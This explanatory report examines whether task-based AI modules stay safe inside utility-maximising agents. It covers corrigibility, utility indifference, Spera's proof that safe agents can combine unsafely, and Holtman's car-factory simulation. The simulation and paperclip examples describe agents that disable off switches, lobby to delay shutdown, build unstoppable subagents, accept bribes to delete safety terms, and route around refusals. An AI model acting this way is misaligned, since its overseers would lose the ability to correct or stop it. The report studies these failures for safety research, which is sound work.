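# Task-based agents as subcomponents of utility-maximising agents

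## What a task-based agent, a utility maximiser and a module are

A task-based agent is an AI system meant to do limited jobs that people give it, each achievable with bounded effort and resources. A utility maximiser is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score under a fixed utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. Some AI safety researchers think task-based agents are less dangerous to build than utility maximisers. Engineers can also combine the two, so that a maximiser gives parts of its work to a task-based agent and uses the results. It is an open question whether the task-based agent's safety carries over to the combined system.

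The module is the bounded part that executes tasks, and the outer agent is the larger agent that contains the module, calls it and uses its results. A subagent is a module that chooses actions over several steps. A safety property is a stated condition on behaviour, such as stopping on command or never producing a certain output. The module, the whole system or both can have such a property. A safety property survives composition if the whole system has it because the module has it.

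### Just painting the cars pink

The idea of a task-based agent comes from debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with at least the broad competence of a person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set it out on the website Arbital. His *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) describes an AGI that carries out short-term goals its users identify to it, rather than planning for the long term and running open-ended operations of its own. His test request is to paint all the cars on Earth pink, and to *just* do that.

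Most of the difficulty comes from the word "just". The agent must not fill the reachable universe with tiny pink cars, paint everything in sight in case it counts as a car, or use white paint under a pink light because white is cheaper. If it builds self-replicating machines to do the painting, they must stop when the cars are done, and an abort button must stop both them and the agent. Accepting such a button is part of corrigibility, the property of tolerating or assisting correction and shutdown by authorised people. Yudkowsky also rules out building a second AI that paints the cars and then carries on without limit, so the agent must not leave anything unbounded running after it stops.

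Yudkowsky's Arbital article gives four reasons why such an agent might be safer than one with open-ended goals. It can ask its users questions before and during the job, if it notices an ambiguity. It can finish the job for good, with limited effort and in a limited space and time. It needs only enough power to do the job, so its builders can give it no more than that. And if the users can find one job valuable enough to make a decisive difference, they need only work out how to do that job safely, which may be much simpler than describing everything people value.

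The argument from limited power is harder to apply in practice than it looks. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky describes the idea as not running a dangerous search at all, rather than running it and ensuring that it returns the right answer. But greater capability helps with almost any task, so designers would have to suppress the incentive to acquire it in a great many places.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied under the 2016 article that most of these requirements need no separate engineering. In his approach, the agent would treat the instruction "paint all the cars pink" as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve, and it would learn from human judgements such things as that people reject plans with huge side effects. The two sides disagreed mainly about how hard that learning would be and whether anyone could find that out before a mistake would be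 fatal. Both approaches rely on a human to give the task and judge the result.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "genie" for roughly the same thing as a task-based agent. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of part of his book *Superintelligence*, describes a genie as an AI that carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A "sovereign" acts autonomously in the world to pursue objectives that may be long-range, and an "oracle" only answers questions. Bostrom sees little difference between genies and sovereigns, and thinks each of the three types could more or less emulate the others. For example, a genie that gets its next command from a machine as soon as it finishes the last one looks much like a sovereign from outside.

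### What a maximiser does

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an action A as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

The sum runs over the outcomes o. P(o | A) is the probability of the outcome if the agent does A, and U(o) is the outcome's utility. The encyclopedia's example is a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered has a utility of 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so a maximiser takes it. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the three utilities were 4, 2 and 8, their ranking would be the same, but leaving the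 umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

A utility maximiser becomes dangerous when its utility function has no upper limit and counts only one thing. Suppose each paperclip adds one unit of utility. The agent then values metal, money and computing power because they help it make more paperclips, although none of them appears in its utility function. It values its own continued operation for the same reason. Suppose it can make 100 more paperclips tomorrow, but there is an even chance that somebody switches it off tonight. Disabling the switch would use resources that could have made ten of those paperclips. The agent would still disable it, because it expects to make 90 paperclips that way and only 50 if it leaves the switch alone.

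A modest goal does not solve this problem by itself. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* uses the example of the broomstick that Mickey Mouse, as the sorcerer's apprentice, orders to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick's utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by one o'clock, and 0 otherwise. This goal is limited in space and time, and a few buckets are enough to reach the maximum utility. But the broomstick maximises *expected* utility, and it can never be certain that the cauldron is full, because its camera or memory might be faulty. Another bucket might raise the probability from 0.999 to 0.9995, and the utility function has no penalty for pouring it, so the broomstick does. It keeps pouring for the same reason, and the workshop floods.

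A different rule of choice turns this into a real task: accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, carry it out, and do no more. Even this rule permits a plan that floods the workshop, as long as the plan meets the threshold. That is one reason for the interest in mild optimisation, which means pursuing a goal well enough and then stopping, without searching for the best possible result. The limits also have to apply to every subprocess. If a subprocess maximises memory efficiency, the agent as a whole is no longer fully task-like, even if its official goal is modest.

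How much of this applies to real systems is disputed. Bostrom's "instrumental convergence" thesis is that certain intermediate aims would help an agent reach a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, denies that the second claim follows from the first. He says that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues similarly that the usefulness of self-preservation does not establish a catastrophic difficulty in switching agents off without further, strong premises. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He formalises the claim about power and finds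 "at least an element of truth" in it, though it may predict little about an agent whose final goals are unknown, unless that agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

Thorstad's gap is narrower for a strict utility maximiser than for people. Such an agent by definition takes the action that scores highest, so a drawback deters it only if its utility function counts that drawback. His objection is a good reason to doubt that future AI systems will have utility functions as simple as the paperclip maximiser's, but it does not change which action scores highest for an agent that has such a function.

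### One inside the other

Now put a task-based module inside a maximiser. The outer agent has its utility function and some model of the world, and it works in a loop:

1. It considers the requests it could send to the module, along with whatever it could do without the module.
2. For each request, it estimates what the module would return and what use it could make of the result.
3. It sends the request with the highest expected utility, unless doing something else scores higher.
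4. The module answers the question or does the job, within its limits, and stops.
5. The outer agent adds the result to what it knows and starts again.

The value of sending a request x is Σ P(y | x) × V(y), where y ranges over the results the module might return and V(y) is the expected utility of the best thing the outer agent can do once it has y. The module's limits affect this value only through P(y | x). If the module always refuses a certain request, the value of sending it is V(refusal), which is probably low. The outer agent then moves on to another request, because it has no reason to respect the refusal.

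Yudkowsky's four reasons apply differently when the task-based agent is a module inside a utility maximiser. The module now consults the maximiser, as its "user", about ambiguities. Each job still ends, but nothing ends the series of jobs. The module is still weak, but the maximiser can do the planning it lacks. The maximiser also chooses the jobs, a choice that was supposed to be made by careful people looking for something both valuable and safe to specify.

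A pocket calculator, one of Bostrom's examples of narrow oracles that already exist, is a simpler case. If a program whose goal is to maximise a shop's profit uses a calculator ten thousand times a day to work out prices, the calculator considered alone is still a tool that turns sums into answers. The program and the calculator considered together are an agent that pursues profit, although the calculator itself hasn't changed.

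In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system is an agent always depends on choices the observer makes first. They start from a standard account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to serve that goal, and they argue that whether a system meets any of these conditions depends on such a choice. For the boundary, they cite Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick, where an observer can count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings. The argument is philosophical and has no formal proof, but its practical lesson doesn't depend on accepting all of it. People who call a system safe because it is "only a tool" have chosen where to draw its boundary, and the consequences they care about may depend on a larger system that contains it.

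### Subsystem alignment

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI have studied how the parts of such agents interact, mostly with the opposite danger in mind, that a part will work against the whole. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), they use "subsystem alignment" for the problem of ensuring that subsystems do not work against each other and that no subprocess optimises for an unintended goal. They imagine an agent that wants to save the world, needs money for it, and starts a subagent that cares only about making money. The subagent might then propose plans that look like ordinary ways to make money but destroy the world to make even more.

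Demski and Garrabrant also sketch a "straw" design with two subsystems. One forms beliefs and wants only for them to be accurate. The other acts, and uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the acting subsystem becomes much more capable than the believing one, it may find that the easiest way to do well is to fool the believing one into thinking that things are going well. They say that treating the two subsystems as separate agents is "not particularly realistic". They use the example to illustrate a requirement they call robustness to relative scale, that a design should not depend on its parts being about equally powerful.

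Demski and Garrabrant see reasons why designers end up with parts that have different aims, even though it would be simpler not to have them. Splitting a problem into subgoals may be the only efficient way to solve it. For example, a house-building agent may need a subsystem that designs stairs only as parts of houses. If that subsystem has the whole goal of building houses, it is just a second house-builder inside the first. So it gets a narrower goal, and the designers must then find a way to make it do its job rather than convince the rest of the system that it is doing it. Other misaligned parts may arise by accident, when a search through many possible programs finds one that is itself an optimiser. Demski and Garrabrant expect less trouble from subsystems that people design entirely by hand.

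abramdemski and Garrabrant (2018), in *Subsystem Alignment*, had already posted this material on the forum LessWrong (the first name is Demski's username), and readers there pushed back. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the argument seems to assume subagents with long-term goals. A subagent could instead pursue its subgoal for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions, or by "normal" strategies only. Shah's own example is writing a post. The writer just aims at a good post, without thinking about how it serves any larger goal, and still does not recheck every word or squeeze every sentence for maximum information. A commenter called nostalgebraist added that many useful subsystems have very narrow outputs. One of the models this commenter worked on could only choose which items to show a user, and not much could go wrong even with a superhuman intelligence in its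 place. Another reader, Davidmanheim, answered that cleverness was beside the point, because any subsystem that receives less than the full objective has an incompletely specified goal.

Shah's bounded subagents are task-based agents under another name. The objection seems right that a subagent with a deadline and a short list of permitted actions has little room to fight the outer agent. But these limits only protect the outer agent from the module. If the outer agent is the dangerous one, a well-behaved module may make it more effective.

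### How a module's safety can fail to carry over

This can happen in at least three ways. The names used for them here are this report's own labels for comparing systems, not established terms.

Input selection is the outer agent's choice of which requests the module receives. Even if a fact-checker never passes a false sentence, an editor can produce a misleading article by sending her only true sentences that flatter one candidate. *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?*, a forum post about systems with no built-in preferences about the outside world, gives a more extreme example in which a switch joins two programs. InertBot does nothing, and DevilBot tries to bring about the worst outcomes it can. The combined system has no fixed goal, since its behaviour depends on the switch. The post therefore adds a second condition, that a random sample of the system's behaviour should have a negligible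 chance of being a dangerous optimiser. It says large language models can come close to meeting this condition, because finding the input that produces a DevilBot would take effort. That is some reassurance when the inputs come from people with ordinary purposes, but much less when they come from a maximiser, which will make that effort if a DevilBot would raise its score.

Recombination is when the outer agent combines separately harmless outputs into something harmful. Suppose one neighbour tells a burglar that the family at number 12 is away until Sunday, and another, in a different conversation, tells him that the family keeps a spare key under a flowerpot. The burglar can now get into the house. Both neighbours could have followed a sensible rule about what to tell strangers, but the rule wouldn't prevent this if they applied it to each remark separately.

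Bypass means that the outer agent replaces, alters or works around the module when the module's limits would lower the outer agent's utility. Suppose an accountant refuses to sign false accounts. The owner of the firm can find another accountant, change the figures after she has signed, or move the awkward deals to a company whose books she never sees, even though her refusal is perfectly reliable. As in the umbrella example, he compares what the options are worth to him. If honest accounts are worth 5 and the workaround is worth 4, he keeps her on, but a modest change in the stakes can reverse the decision. Making her stricter would only make the workaround more attractive.

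## Two safe parts that are unsafe together: a three-capability example

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two AI agents may be able to reach a forbidden result together even if neither can reach it alone. Similarly, a burglar might learn from one neighbour that a family is away and from another where the spare key is. The proof needs only three capabilities and one rule, so a reader can check every step by hand.

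### Capabilities and their closure

In Spera's model, a capability is something a system can do, such as searching for flights or looking up a customer's profile. Some capabilities make others possible. In an ordinary network diagram, an arrow from u to v means that having u is enough to get v. But many capabilities require several others at once. For example, a travel agent can't issue an itinerary before booking both the flight and the hotel. Spera therefore uses a hypergraph, in which one arrow can start from several capabilities together.

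A capability hypergraph consists of a finite set V of capabilities and a list of rules S → T, where S and T are sets of capabilities with no member in common. A rule gives an agent everything in T if the agent has everything in S, and nothing otherwise.

The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything an agent can eventually reach if it starts with A. We compute it by starting with A and, in each round, adding what every rule gives if its left side is already in the set, until a round adds nothing new. Since V is finite, this stops after at most as many rounds as there are capabilities.

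Spera's running example is a trip to Paris. The agent starts with two capabilities, reading the customer's request and looking up the customer's profile. With the request, it can search for flights and hotels and check visa rules. With the profile and both searches, it can find the best price. It can then book a flight using the price and the visa check, and a hotel using the price alone. After two more rounds, it can also issue the itinerary, sell insurance, recommend local activities and offer a discounted package, which needs the flight, the hotel and the insurance. The closure of the two starting capabilities contains all twelve capabilities.

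A plan for reaching a goal exists exactly when the goal is in the closure, and the closure never shrinks when an agent gains a capability. Both facts depend on the assumption that using a capability doesn't use it up and that nobody takes it away. This assumption fits knowledge well, but it fits a task-based agent less well if the agent is safe partly because it gives up its access when the job is done.

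### The proof

Let F be the set of forbidden capabilities. A set A is safe if cl(A) contains nothing from F. By the theorem, two safe sets A and B can have an unsafe union A ∪ B.

Take V = {u1, u2, f} and F = {f}, with the single rule {u1, u2} → {f}. One agent has A = {u1} and the other has B = {u2}.

- The rule needs u2, which the first agent lacks, so cl(A) = {u1}. This doesn't contain f, so A is safe.
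- The rule needs u1, which the second agent lacks, so cl(B) = {u2}, and B is safe as well.
- Together they have {u1, u2}. Now the rule applies, so cl(A ∪ B) = {u1, u2, f}, which contains f.

The proof doesn't require either agent to malfunction or have a harmful goal. It also works if the rule succeeds only some of the time. If having both u1 and u2 leads to f with a probability of 20 per cent, and the acceptable limit is 1 per cent, the two agents together far exceed the limit even though each alone is within it.

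*Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), a companion paper that restates the model in a database language, gives a business example. A billing agent has capabilities c1 to c5, and a payment agent has c1, c2 and c10. Having c3 and c10 together leads to c12, which a security standard for payment cards forbids. The payment agent is unsafe on its own, although Spera presents both agents as individually safe. Another rule in the same appendix derives c3 from c1 alone, so the payment agent can reach c12 without the billing agent. Judging by the listed rules, removing c1 from the payment agent repairs the example. The theorem doesn't depend on this example, but the error shows how easily a person can miss a two-step chain, even in a system with twelve capabilities.

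### Why the joint rule matters

The failure can't happen if every rule has a single capability on its left side. In that case, anything in cl(A ∪ B) has a chain of arrows leading back to one starting capability. That capability belongs to A or to B. If it belongs to A, the first agent could have followed the whole chain alone, and the same goes for B. So

cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B),

and if f is in neither closure on the right, it isn't in the one on the left. (Spera states this equation only for closures that don't overlap, but the argument from chains doesn't need that condition.) With rules like these, an inspector could check the agents one at a time and be sure about the group.

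With joint rules, the inspector has to look at the group. Spera's test uses minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe but become safe if any one member is removed. In the three-capability example, these are {u1, u2} and {f}. A coalition of agents is unsafe exactly when its combined capabilities include a minimal unsafe set. If we remove capabilities from an unsafe coalition one by one, as long as what remains is still unsafe, we end up with a minimal unsafe set. Conversely, a coalition that includes an unsafe set can reach everything that set can reach, including the forbidden capability.

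An inspector could draw up the list of minimal unsafe sets once and compare every new coalition with it. The definition gives a fast way to test whether a given set belongs on the list, which is to compute the closure of the set and then the closure with each member removed in turn. Spera claims that this decision is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method is likely to exist, but the claim seems to be mistaken. The list can be very long, however. Suppose f needs ten ingredients, and an agent that lacks an ingredient can get it from either of two other capabilities. There are then more than 59,000 minimal unsafe sets. For a single coalition, it is easier to compute the closure of the combined capabilities directly. Either way, the inspector must know what every member can do and every rule by which capabilities combine.

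### How common joint dependencies are

Spera looked for joint dependencies in 900 trajectories (records of tasks that involve several software tools) from two public benchmarks, ToolBench and TaskBench. At least one joint dependency appeared in 42.6 per cent of them (95 per cent confidence interval 39.4 to 45.8). The rate was lower for TaskBench, at 36.5 per cent. TaskBench also has the better labels, because people had verified its dependencies, while a program inferred those in ToolBench. Two people who labelled a tenth of the ToolBench sample by hand agreed well with each other, but this doesn't show that they agreed with the program.

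Spera then compared planners on the trajectories with joint dependencies. In 38.2 per cent of these trajectories, a baseline planner committed "AND-violations", taking a step when only some of its prerequisites were in place, such as issuing the Paris itinerary with no hotel booked. The planner based on the hypergraph committed none, but it couldn't have, since the hypergraph determines what counts as a violation.

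Neither figure measures harm. The first counts how often a task needs several things at once, and most such tasks are presumably harmless. The second counts planning errors, which are the opposite of the error the theorem is about. The baseline planner behaves as if u1 alone were enough to get f, so if someone used it as a safety check, it would raise a false alarm about the first agent rather than overlook the danger of the pair.

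The 38.2 per cent figure has other problems. Spera attributes it to a subset of 280 ToolBench trajectories, but its confidence interval (33.4 to 43.1) is as narrow as we would expect from all 383 cases with joint dependencies. Spera's Datalog paper also gives the same two percentages for 900 sessions of a telecoms company's system with twelve capabilities, which conflicts with the ToolBench description. We can probably conclude that joint dependencies are common in work with several tools, but not much more.

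The three-capability example also disproves the paper's Theorem 8.4. The theorem states that the growth of the closure is submodular, which means that a new capability never adds more when the agent already has others. But gaining u2 adds only u2 to the closure of an agent with no capabilities, while it adds both u2 and f to the closure of an agent that has u1. The paper's guarantee about acquiring capabilities greedily, one best step at a time, relies on this theorem, so it no longer holds either. The proof about the two safe agents does not use the theorem.

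### What computer security already knew

Spera acknowledges that the mathematical observation is not new, and that security researchers have studied for decades how people gain forbidden access by combining permissions. But Spera also concludes that better design of the components cannot fix the failure. Older work on joining secure computer systems suggests that this goes too far. Some properties carry over when engineers join parts, and engineers can often replace one that doesn't with a stronger one that does.

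The easy properties are conditions on single runs, where a run is one complete history of a system's inputs and outputs. An observer can check such a condition by looking at each run separately. One example is "the printer never prints a word on the banned list". A printer that meets this condition for every possible input still meets it inside a larger system, because the larger system can't make the printer do anything it couldn't already do. If every part that can print meets the condition, the whole system does too.

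"Never reaches f" is also a condition on single runs, but it failed in the three-capability example because each agent met it only when alone. An assume-guarantee contract makes such a proviso explicit by stating what a part guarantees and what it assumes about its surroundings. The first agent's contract would be "does not reach f, provided that nobody supplies u2". Before joining the two agents, an engineer must check this assumption against what the second agent does. The check fails, so the engineer learns of the problem before connecting them, though the contract doesn't make the pair safe. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport worked out a general principle for composing specifications with such assumptions, but it applies only to conditions on single runs, as McLean (1994) points out in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*.

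Many secrecy properties are not of this kind. Suppose a computer has two groups of users: High, who handle secrets, and Low, who must not learn them. Noninterference means that nothing High does affects what Low sees. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) gives the original test for systems without randomness: if all of High's inputs are deleted, Low's outputs must stay the same. For systems with some randomness, it uses a related property called deducibility security, which requires that Low can never rule out any possible sequence of High's inputs from what Low sees.

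An observer can't judge secrecy from one run, because it depends on which other runs were possible. McLean shows this with a system that can produce every conceivable run. Low learns nothing from it, since anything Low sees could have occurred with any secret. But if we remove all runs except those in which Low's next output repeats High's last input, Low can read the secrets, even though the secure system could also produce each remaining run. Joining two systems also removes runs, because the output of one has to match the input of the other, so it can destroy secrecy in the same way.

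Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* has a neat example, in the chapter *Multilevel security* (2020). A device takes two secret bits, H1 and H2, and generates a random bit R. It sends R to a secret output, H3, and publishes

L = H1 ⊕ H2 ⊕ R,

where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Considered alone, the device is provably secure. L is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the secrets are, so Low learns nothing from it. Now run a cable from the secret output H3 to the secret input H2. The second input is then R, and the device publishes H1 ⊕ R ⊕ R, which is just H1. Low can read the secret directly. The device still works exactly as designed, and the cable only carries a secret from one secret socket to another.

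Ross Anderson also describes the cascade problem, a failure of official rules. The Orange Book, a set of US government standards for secure computers, led to limits on the range of classification levels one machine could handle. A machine graded B3 could generally handle Unclassified to Secret material, or Confidential to Top Secret, but no machine could handle both Unclassified and Top Secret. An organisation could still connect two B3 machines at the Secret level, one handling Unclassified and Secret material and the other Secret and Top Secret. Each machine complied with the rule, but together they handled the full range from Unclassified to Top Secret, which the rule was meant to prevent.

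McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, studied the general problem for noninterference and conjectured that it comes from feedback, where a part's output eventually affects its own input. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved that noninterference is preserved when systems are joined without feedback. They also found a way to join systems with feedback that preserves it. McLean obtained a similar result for a version of noninterference that allows randomness. This version is preserved when one system passes its output to the next, but not always when the second system can also send output back to the first.

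This matters for a module inside an outer agent because the two form a feedback loop, in which each result affects the next request. The theorems are about secrecy, so they don't directly settle whether other safety properties of a module carry over. But they suggest that how parts behave in a one-way pipeline is a poor guide to how they behave in a loop.

### Choosing a stronger property

*A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) addresses this problem by requiring each part to have a stronger property, restrictiveness, which limits what users can infer about sensitive information. It shows that any collection of restrictive systems forms a restrictive whole. Brackin and colleagues built their security theories on restrictiveness for that reason.

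Another such property is separability. McLean defines a system as separable if any history of High's inputs *and outputs* can occur together with any history of Low's. Anderson's device fails this test. If H1 is 1 and both H2 and H3 are 0, then L has to be 1, so High's history determines what Low sees. An inspector who required separability would have rejected the device without considering the cable. But separability also rules out useful systems, because it forbids Low's actions from affecting High. For instance, a separable system can't send High a log of what Low does.

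The same approach works for capabilities, contrary to Spera's conclusion. Suppose K is a closed set of capabilities (cl(K) = K) that contains nothing forbidden, and each agent may have only capabilities from K. If A and B both lie within K, so does A ∪ B. The closure of A ∪ B then lies within cl(K), which is K, so the pair can't reach anything forbidden. The same reasoning covers any number of agents, and the inspector can check them one at a time.

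In this example, K could be {u1}, which amounts to banning u2. This excludes the second agent, even though that agent would do no harm by itself. The ban is practical if u2 is a rare permission, but probably hopeless if u2 is the ability to write a computer program.

All these guarantees require every part, including the outer agent, to have the stronger property. A maximiser with wide knowledge and many tools is unlikely to stay within K. If it already has u2, adding a module that offers only u1 completes the forbidden set, however carefully the module's builders limited it.

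### What a maximiser adds

Spera proves that a harmful combination can exist, but the chance of someone choosing it depends on who is combining the capabilities. Suppose an outer agent can call on modules with twenty capabilities between them, and only one pair of these leads to f. A user who picked one of the 190 possible pairs at random would have a 1 in 190 chance of picking the harmful one. A maximiser compares all 190 by how well they serve its goal, and if f serves that goal best, it picks the harmful pair the first time.

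A maximiser will also take steps that are only worthwhile together. Suppose that acquiring u1 reduces utility by one, acquiring u2 reduces it by another one, and f is worth ten. An agent that looks only one step ahead acquires neither, because each alone is a loss. A maximiser compares whole plans, and acquiring both is worth eight. This is one way a less thorough optimiser could be safer with the same modules.

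The search isn't necessarily difficult either. In Spera's model, an inspector can check whether f is within reach using a procedure that also produces the steps leading there, in time roughly proportional to the size of the hypergraph. A maximiser can run the same procedure. Real systems don't come with a complete list of rules, so both have to discover how capabilities combine. The inspector has to find every dangerous rule, because the maximiser needs only one that the inspector missed.

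The planner can also be a human. Will Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that people have already combined AI models for harmful ends, even though the models were trained to refuse harmful requests. Anderson adds that a group of agents may also lack good properties, such as corrigibility, that all its members have.

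In this model, if the list of rules is complete and f is not in the closure of the combined capabilities of the modules and the outer agent, no plan reaches f, whatever the maximiser's goal. This guarantee also holds for a smarter maximiser, unless its intelligence brings new capabilities or reveals new rules, and greater intelligence is likely to do both.

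## Stopping a maximiser's subagents: the car factory simulation

Spera's model assumes that nobody takes a capability away from an agent, so it has no off switch. People can stop a task-based agent, which is one of the main reasons for wanting one. But if a maximiser builds such an agent to do part of its work, the maximiser decides whether the new agent has an off switch and when to use it. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulated a maximiser that runs a car factory and can build a second assembly line with its own subagent. Whether the maximiser gives that subagent a stop function depends on how it values its own shutdown.

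### Five conditions for a shutdown button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) requires a corrigible agent to let its programmers alter it or turn it off, not to try to deceive or manipulate them, and to repair broken safety measures or at least report them. The agent must also preserve the programmers' control when it builds new subsystems or modifies itself, so it may create new agents only if they are corrigible too.

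Soares and colleagues study a small part of this problem, a maximiser with a shutdown button. They set five conditions on its utility function:

1. It must give the agent a reason to shut down if somebody presses the button.
2. It must not give the agent a reason to prevent the press.
3. It must not give the agent a reason to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. It must give the agent a reason to build subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
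5. Otherwise, the agent should maximise its normal utility function, U_N.

The fourth condition covers modules. Without it, an agent could obey its own shutdown button and still leave machines running that nobody can stop.

### Paying the agent for what it loses

Suppose the agent maximises U_N until somebody presses the button, and from then on maximises U_S, a function that rewards shutting down. If shutting down is worth less to it than carrying on, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If shutting down is worth more, it has a reason to press the button itself, or to do something alarming so that people press it. To avoid both incentives, the two values would have to match exactly. But the value of carrying on changes all the time, so an agent that started out indifferent would stop being indifferent if, for example, it won the lottery.

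Utility indifference is a way to keep the two values equal. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A clever AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person, so Armstrong proposed making it indifferent instead. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, an agent that has taken action a and then sees somebody press the button receives U_S plus a compensating term:

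f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

Here E[U_N | no press; a] is the normal utility the agent expects after action a if nobody presses the button. The first term compensates the agent for what it loses through the press, and the second subtracts what it expects to get from shutting down. The agent's expected total is therefore E[U_N | no press; a] whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up any normal utility to change the chance of a press.

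Unfortunately, it won't give up any normal utility to keep its subagents stoppable either. Soares and colleagues use the example of an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose the project is worth 100 in normal utility, or 99 if the agent takes the time to add a stop function. If somebody presses the button, U_S is 0 if the machines stop and −1,000 if they carry on. After a press, the agent's totals are:

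- with the stop function, 0 + (99 − 0) = 99
- without it, −1,000 + (100 + 1,000) = 100.

The agent therefore leaves out the stop function. A penalty of a million would make no difference, because the compensation would grow by the same amount. If the stop function cost nothing, the agent would be indifferent between including it and leaving it out.

Soares and colleagues trace the failure to a tension between the fourth and fifth conditions. If an agent behaves exactly like a U_N maximiser until the button is pressed, it can't spend any resources on stop functions. It has to spend some, but they also warn against telling it to preserve its shutdown behaviour no matter what it takes, since it might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could stop.

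### The car factory

In each time step, Holtman's agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. Each petrol car earns a reward of 2 until people press a button meaning "stop petrol car production", and −2 after that. An electric car always earns 1. By default, people press the button at the end of the sixth step, but the agent can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

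The agent predicts the future by running a copy of the simulated world, and it chooses the actions with the highest total reward, multiplying each reward by 0.9 for every step of delay. It doesn't learn or make mistakes, so its behaviour shows what its reward function encourages.

With no compensation, the agent lobbies for a later press. In the standard setting, one act of lobbying delays the press by 0.6 of a step. A step of petrol production is worth 10 more than a step of electric production, so the delay is worth about 6 before discounting. To lobby, the agent gives up one petrol car, worth 2.

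Holtman's compensating term, calculated when the button is pressed, is the value of continuing under the normal rewards minus the value of continuing under the new ones. With this term, the agent builds petrol cars for six steps, then switches to electric cars, and never lobbies, however powerful its lobbying would be.

But the agent now invests roughly as if nobody will ever press the button. In one run, it spends the sixth step improving its petrol line, and someone presses the button before it can use the improvement. In another, something will disable the electric line at the tenth step. The agent could prevent this in the third step by making one fewer car, but it doesn't, and the factory stands idle from the tenth step on.

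To fix this, Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 for each step before the press in which the best value the agent could achieve under the new rewards is below 5. The compensation after a press includes the same penalty, so the agent can't escape it by changing the time of the press. With this penalty, the agent gives up the one car and saves the electric line.

### A second assembly line

In the next experiment, the agent can interrupt production to build a second line that makes only petrol cars, ten per step, under the control of a subagent. One type of subagent stops when the main agent sends it a signal. The other can't process the signal and goes on building petrol cars whatever happens. Both types cost the same. Holtman tried four versions of the main agent:

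| Main agent | Subagent it builds | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | Stoppable | Yes, to delay the press |
| Full compensation | Either, as it is indifferent | None |
| Full compensation and the penalty | Stoppable | None |
| 90 per cent of the compensation | Stoppable | A little, to delay the press |

The agent with no compensation builds a stoppable line because it expects the press and would lose 20 in every later step if the line were unstoppable. Taking account of what happens after the press also leads it to lobby. Full compensation removes the lobbying, but it also removes the reason to build a stoppable line.

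The penalty restores that reason. After the press, an unstoppable second line would lose 20 per step while the main line earned only 10 from electric cars. The best achievable value would be negative, well below the threshold of 5, and a loss of 10,000 is far more than the second line could ever earn. The version with 90 per cent of the compensation still bears a tenth of the loss, which is enough to make it avoid the unstoppable line but also to lobby a little.

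Even a stoppable line doesn't stop at once. The signal takes one step to arrive, and the two agents with full compensation send it only after the press, so the second line makes another ten unwanted cars. The agent with no compensation sends the signal just before the press to avoid the loss of 20.

The penalty applies only below a threshold, so it does not rule out smaller unstoppable lines. Suppose the second line made four petrol cars per step instead of ten. After a press, it would lose 8 per step while the main line earned 10, for a net gain of 2. If the factory ran indefinitely, that gain would be worth 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 with Holtman's discounting. This is above the threshold of 5, so the penalty would not apply and the agent would again be indifferent between the two types of subagent.

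Soares and colleagues had already objected to penalties in general. They compared adding one to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns the bread, where it would compete with the heating coil. A maximiser penalised for some bad behaviour still has a reason to search for versions of it that the penalty doesn't cover. Holtman's penalty is better than a list of forbidden acts because it depends on what the agent could still achieve after a press, but it doesn't account for harm that the new rewards leave out.

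### Bribes and sabotage

The fourth condition covers successors, including modified versions of the agent, as well as subagents. The agent normally protects its reward function because a successor with different rewards would score worse on the current ones. Holtman tested this with a "Bribal Cat", which offers extra petrol cars if the agent deletes its compensating term. The agent refuses four cars and accepts six, and its successor then lobbies against the press. With an extra penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, equal to the value of 5,000 petrol cars, the agent refuses 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006, as expected.

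The compensating term has another weakness. Because it subtracts the value of carrying on under the new rewards, the agent gains by making that value look smaller. The LessWrong page *utility indifference* describes a similar term as flawed for this reason, citing an argument by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein.

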